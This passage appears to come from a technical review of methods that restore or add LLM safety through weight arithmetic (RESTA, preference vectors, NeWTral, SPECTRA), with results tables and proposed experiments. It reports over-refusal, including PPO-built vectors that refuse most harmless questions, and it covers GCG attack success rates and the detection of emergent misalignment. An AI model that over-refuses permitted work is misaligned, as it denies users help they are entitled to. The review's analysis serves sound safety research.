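| Medical answers, Llama 3.1 8B | 11% / 44 | 91% / 18 | 99% / 42 |
| Medical answers, Qwen2.5 7B | 21% / 44 | 99% / 34 | 99% / 42 |

RESTA did badly on Llama, but this version added the vector at full strength, twice the strength Bhardwaj and colleagues used. A lower strength might have done better on both measures.

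The results are good evidence that much of the damage from a safety vector can be separated from its benefit. They are weaker evidence that the filter isolates safety, because the main output directions on harmful requests reflect everything the model does with those requests, including reading English and starting a reply. The paper's theoretical argument needs to show that the damaging part of the vector isn't among these directions, but it assumes this instead.

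Two simple controls would help: directions chosen from harmless requests, and an equal number of random directions. If either worked as well, the benefit would come from reducing the vector rather than finding safety directions. The experiments also do not test for over-refusal, so a model that refuses borderline harmless requests could still get a perfect safety score.

### Training on opposite preferences

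Another way to match two models is to give them the same examples with opposite labels. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, started with base models that they had fine-tuned on Alpaca. They used DPO to train one copy to prefer the more harmless reply in each pair, then trained another copy with the preferred and rejected replies swapped. Subtracting the second from the first gives a harmlessness vector, and the same procedure with helpfulness labels gives a helpfulness vector:

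θ_new = θ_start + a(θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful) + b(θ_harmless − θ_harmful)

The user can change a and b without more training. Scores changed smoothly as the researchers varied each number from −1 to 1.

Both copies see the same prompts and the same replies, so any change they have in common cancels. How much cancels depends on the angle between the two training changes. If exactly opposite labels caused exactly opposite changes, the cosine similarity would be −1. For harmlessness, it was −0.68 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.47 in Mistral 7B. If the two changes are equally long, the share of each one's squared size that cancels is

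(1 + cosine) / 2,

or about 16% in Llama and 27% in Mistral.

Liang and colleagues found that the full vectors worked better than the positive halves alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmlessness score was 3.25 with the full vectors and 1.27 with the positive halves. They take this as evidence that the two halves contain different information. But if the halves are equally long, the full harmlessness vector is about 1.8 times as long as its positive half, and some of the gain may come from that extra length. Scaling the positive half up to the same length would show how much.

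Pairing did not prevent over-refusal. The researchers repeated the procedure with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that trains a model against a learned reward. They then measured how often each model refused ordinary factual questions:

| Model | Harmlessness: DPO vectors | PPO vectors | Harmless questions refused: DPO vectors | PPO vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
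| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.59 | 5.48 | 16% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 5.93 | 10% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.47 | 3.11 | 26% | 83% |

A developer who looked only at the harmlessness scores would choose the PPO vectors and get a model that refuses most harmless questions.

The PPO vectors were also much less consistent than the DPO vectors. Across three random seeds, each half of the harmlessness pair had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 from run to run, but the difference between the halves had a similarity of only 0.21. The two halves probably shared a large change that repeated in every run, and subtraction removed it, leaving a smaller change that depended more on the seed. The DPO vectors had a similarity of 0.999.

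### Opposite traits

Contrastive weight arithmetic, a method from 2025, does something similar with character traits. Researchers have a model answer simple questions twice, once with an instruction to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and once with an instruction to show its opposite. They then remove the instructions, fine-tune one LoRA copy on each set of answers, and subtract one copy's weights from the other's. Both copies learn to answer the same questions in the same format, so the weight changes due to format should cancel.

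Adding a sycophancy vector built this way changed the content of the model's answers as well as their tone. Activation steering had less effect on the content and generalised less well. A test of refusal started with a model that had learned never to refuse maths problems. A weight vector built from a narrow set of extremely harmful questions helped the model refuse harmful requests phrased as maths problems, while activation steering on the same refusal data did not. Mixing refusals into the training data also worked surprisingly well, so this result doesn't show that a developer needs weight arithmetic.

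These vectors can also help detect problems. For most of the models tested, the cosine similarity between a fine-tuning change and an "evil" vector showed which models had been trained on data that causes emergent misalignment, without requiring any harmful output. This is limited support for the claim that safety can be read from weights, because the method needs a reference vector whose meaning is already known from behaviour. The checks for side effects were mostly multiple-choice questions, which would miss many changes in style or persona.

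### Changes in tone, length and persona

Subtracting the weights of one model in a close pair from the other's cancels what the two share, but not a feature that always accompanies the safety label. For example, answers that comply with harmful requests are usually longer than refusals. If refusals in the training data average 50 words and compliant answers average 300 (invented numbers), the safety vector may make the model's answers shorter too. It may also encode other differences between the two copies, such as the compliant copy's more willing tone and the way it opens its answers.

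Persona is harder to separate from safety. If harmful training causes emergent misalignment in the compliant copy, subtracting that copy adds the opposite change in character to the safety vector. That change could make other models safer, but it could also affect how they talk to users about ordinary subjects.

In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) encountered this when they tried to make specialist LoRA adapters safer. They trained adapters for base models in eight subjects, including medicine, law and chemistry. Each adapter had a counterpart trained on the same material plus safety data. They then trained small neural networks, called translators, to turn an unsafe adapter's weights into those of its safe counterpart.

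The stronger translator made models refuse many harmful requests, but it also replaced the specialist's clinical tone with that of a generic assistant, even on harmless questions. It lowered accuracy on knowledge questions by an average of 23 points across seven models. Arazzi and colleagues attribute this drop to over-refusal. The safe counterparts lost only 2.8 points, so the safety data was not the main cause.

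The translator seems to have learned an average safe adapter. Translated adapters for different subjects had a cosine similarity of 0.91, compared with only 0.085 for the real safe adapters. A gentler translator kept the specialist tone but left more harmful answers. The final method, NeWTral, mixes the two translators separately for each weight matrix. It reduced the average attack success rate from about 70% to 13%, and its answers stayed 88% similar to the original specialist's.

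NeWTral was less effective on 14 adapters published by other people. Across these adapters, the share of responses to misuse prompts that were both harmful and coherent fell from 49.2% to 34.9%, and two adapters became slightly less safe.

### Corrections that differ between adapters

Arazzi and colleagues also used their pairs to test whether one safety correction could work for every subject. They computed each subject's correction by subtracting the unsafe adapter from the safe one. In Qwen2.5 7B, the corrections for different subjects were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028. The researchers conclude that no fixed direction can make an arbitrary adapter safe.

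The average similarity of 0.028 is small but well above chance, since two random changes of this size would typically have a similarity below 0.001. If the corrections are equally long, this average means that a component common to all of them could make up about 3% of each one's squared length.

Random variation between training runs may also lower the similarity. An unsafe adapter and its safe counterpart had a similarity of only 0.21, although both were trained on the same subject data. If the two are equally long, the correction between them is about 1.3 times as long as either adapter, and much of it could come from random variation between runs. Training each pair several times and comparing the corrections within a subject would show how much.

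The researchers' results also suggest that a correction can work without pointing in the expected direction. The gentler translator's changes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.10 to the true corrections and were less than a quarter as long. Yet in Llama 3.1 8B, they reduced attack success from 67% to 19% according to one of the three judges. The low similarity shows that one subject's correction is a poor copy of another's, but it doesn't show that a fixed vector would fail. Adding the average correction from seven subjects to an adapter for the eighth would test this directly.

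RESTA helped five fine-tuned models with a single vector for each type of fine-tuning. Those models started from a chat model that already refused harmful requests, so the vector only had to restore that behaviour. But Arazzi and colleagues ran their adapters on base models, where the correction had to supply most of the refusal behaviour.

The corrections' effects on activations were more alike than the corrections themselves. On one adapter that the translators had not seen, NeWTral moved the model's activations along the refusal direction by 36.7 on harmful requests and 6.1 on harmless ones. Weight changes at right angles to each other can have similar effects on activations if they write to the same output direction, as in the earlier example of a safety change and a maths change.

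### Writing the refusal direction into the weights

If fine-tuning mainly weakens the refusal signal, a developer could strengthen that signal without subtracting one model from another. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this with SPECTRA, described in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. They compute the refusal direction r as a difference in means within the original chat model, so most of the assistant format cancels out.

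SPECTRA then edits output matrices in one layer of the fine-tuned model:

W_new = W + α r rᵀΠW

Here Π projects onto the main output directions that W produces on harmful requests. If the original output is h, the new output is

h_new = h + α(rᵀΠh)r.

The edit therefore amplifies an existing signal. As an invented example, suppose r has length 1 and α is 0.5. The edit then adds 3 along the refusal direction for a harmful request with rᵀΠh = 6, but only 0.2 for a harmless request with rᵀΠh = 0.4.

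The researchers tested five specialist models. The table shows the success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for text that makes a model comply, and of harmful requests within each model's own subject. It also shows the change in refusals of harmless requests, in percentage points:

| Fine-tuned model | GCG: before | After | Harmful requests in its subject: before | After | Change in harmless requests refused |
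|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 31% | 6% | 28.8% | 11.6% | +0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, law | 66% | 43% | 17.0% | 6.5% | −0.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, finance | 62% | 47% | 8.5% | 7.1% | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, medicine | 36% | 0% | 20.0% | 5.4% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 66% | 1% | 71.8% | 7.0% | +1.3 |

In the same comparison, SafeMERGE increased refusals of harmless requests by 15 points on average. But these requests were ordinary Alpaca instructions, few of which resemble harmful requests, so this is a fairly easy test for SPECTRA, and XSTest would be a harder one.

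Most scores on specialist and general knowledge tests changed little. The largest drop on a general test was in the Gemma finance model, whose score on BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, fell from 91 to 86. Results in longer conversations were mixed. On a test of remembering earlier instructions, the Gemma finance model's score fell from 29.4 to 13.0, while the Gemma medical model's rose from 10.1 to 23.5. Chhabra and colleagues caution that all the models scored poorly on this test.

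In the medical Llama model, the original chat model's refusal direction worked better than the fine-tuned model's own. In a simpler version of the edit without Π, the original direction reduced GCG's success rate from 31% to 4%, while the fine-tuned model's direction reduced it only to 25%. At the edited layer, the fine-tuned model's output along the refusal direction was also about a quarter smaller, almost entirely because the inputs from earlier layers had changed. The edit therefore compensates for damage in earlier layers instead of reversing it.

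SPECTRA avoids many of the unwanted differences in a model pair, but it addresses only refusal, which is one part of safety.

### Adding safety to other skills

A safety vector that works alone may behave differently when a developer adds it alongside others. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, tested this by training separate task vectors from the same base model and merging them two at a time. If the vectors did not interact, the merged model's next-token scores would be

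logits_predicted = logits_A + logits_B − logits_base.

They measured how far the merged model's actual probabilities were from this prediction, as a percentage of how far they had moved from the base model's. This score is zero if the effects of the two vectors add up exactly. The table shows how much higher it was for code and safety than for code and maths, in percentage points, after the researchers gave all the vectors the same length:

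| Test prompts | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Code | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| General instructions | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| Safety | 2.0 | 3.9 |

A random vector of the same length barely interacted with the code vectors, scoring between 0.1% and 0.5%, so the interaction depends on what the vectors encode and not just on their length.

The prompt format could hide the interaction. On one set of code prompts, the gap between the two pairs was 6.9 points without a template, 0.3 with the training template, and 12.5 with a chat template the vectors had not seen. A follow-up analysis found that the training template made each vector's own effect much larger, so the interaction became a smaller share of the total. A developer who tests a merge only in the training template could miss the interaction.

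Zhu and colleagues measured changes in probabilities rather than harm, so their results show that safety vectors don't simply add to other skills, but they don't show that the merged models were less safe. Liang and colleagues give more direct evidence of a loss of safety. When they added vectors for honesty and emotional support to Llama 3.2 3B, the harmlessness score fell from 3.59 to 2.67, still far above the starting model's −2.27.

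### A test with four models

None of these studies separates safety training from chat format completely. To do so, researchers could train four models from the same base:

- one on harmless questions and answers written as ordinary prose
- one on the same harmless material in a chat template
- one on a mix of harmless material and refusals of harmful requests, all as prose
- one on that same mix in a chat template.

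All four runs should use the same amount of text and the same training settings. The researchers could then test every model on the same harmful requests, both as plain text and in the template. Here are some invented results for the share of requests answered:

| | Without safety data | With safety data | Effect of safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without chat format | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| With chat format | 80% | 10% | −70 points |

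The interaction is the difference between the two effects, −70 − (−15) = −55 points. In this invented case, most of the safety gain depends on the chat format, so a vector from the two prose models would be a poor way to make a chat model safe. If the safety data had reduced harmful answers by 40 points in both rows, the interaction would be zero.

The same subtraction works on the weights:

interaction = (θ_both − θ_format) − (θ_safety − θ_neither)

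This will never be exactly zero, because separate training runs always differ a little. Repeating all four runs with several seeds would show whether it is larger than that variation. The behavioural test is still necessary, because two weight changes can add up exactly and still interact in how they affect the output.

The next step would be to add each safety vector to a new fine-tuned model and measure five things:

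- harmful compliance, with a judge that reads the whole answer instead of looking for refusal phrases
- over-refusal, with a test such as XSTest
- instruction following, with a test such as IFEval
- format, including answer length, language and whether the model ends its turn properly
- persona, using blind ratings of tone and the model's position on the Assistant Axis.

Two controls would help explain the changes. A random vector of the same norm in every matrix would show the effect of disturbing the weights by that amount. A benign-tuning vector would be the chat model minus a copy trained briefly on harmless requests, with answers similar in length and style to those used for the compliant copy. It should contain many of the same changes in tone and length. The results might look like this (all numbers invented):

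| Vector added | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Instructions followed | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3% | 80% | 250 words |
| Safety vector | 10% | 8% | 78% | 180 words |
| Benign-tuning vector | 35% | 3% | 79% | 190 words |
| Random vector | 49% | 3% | 80% | 250 words |

Here the benign-tuning vector reproduces most of the change in length and 15 of the 40 points of safety gain. Those 15 points might come from style or from a real safety effect. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so subtracting a benign-tuned copy can produce a vector that restores them. The researchers would need to choose training data that leaves the copy's refusals intact, and test the copy on harmful requests before using it as a control.
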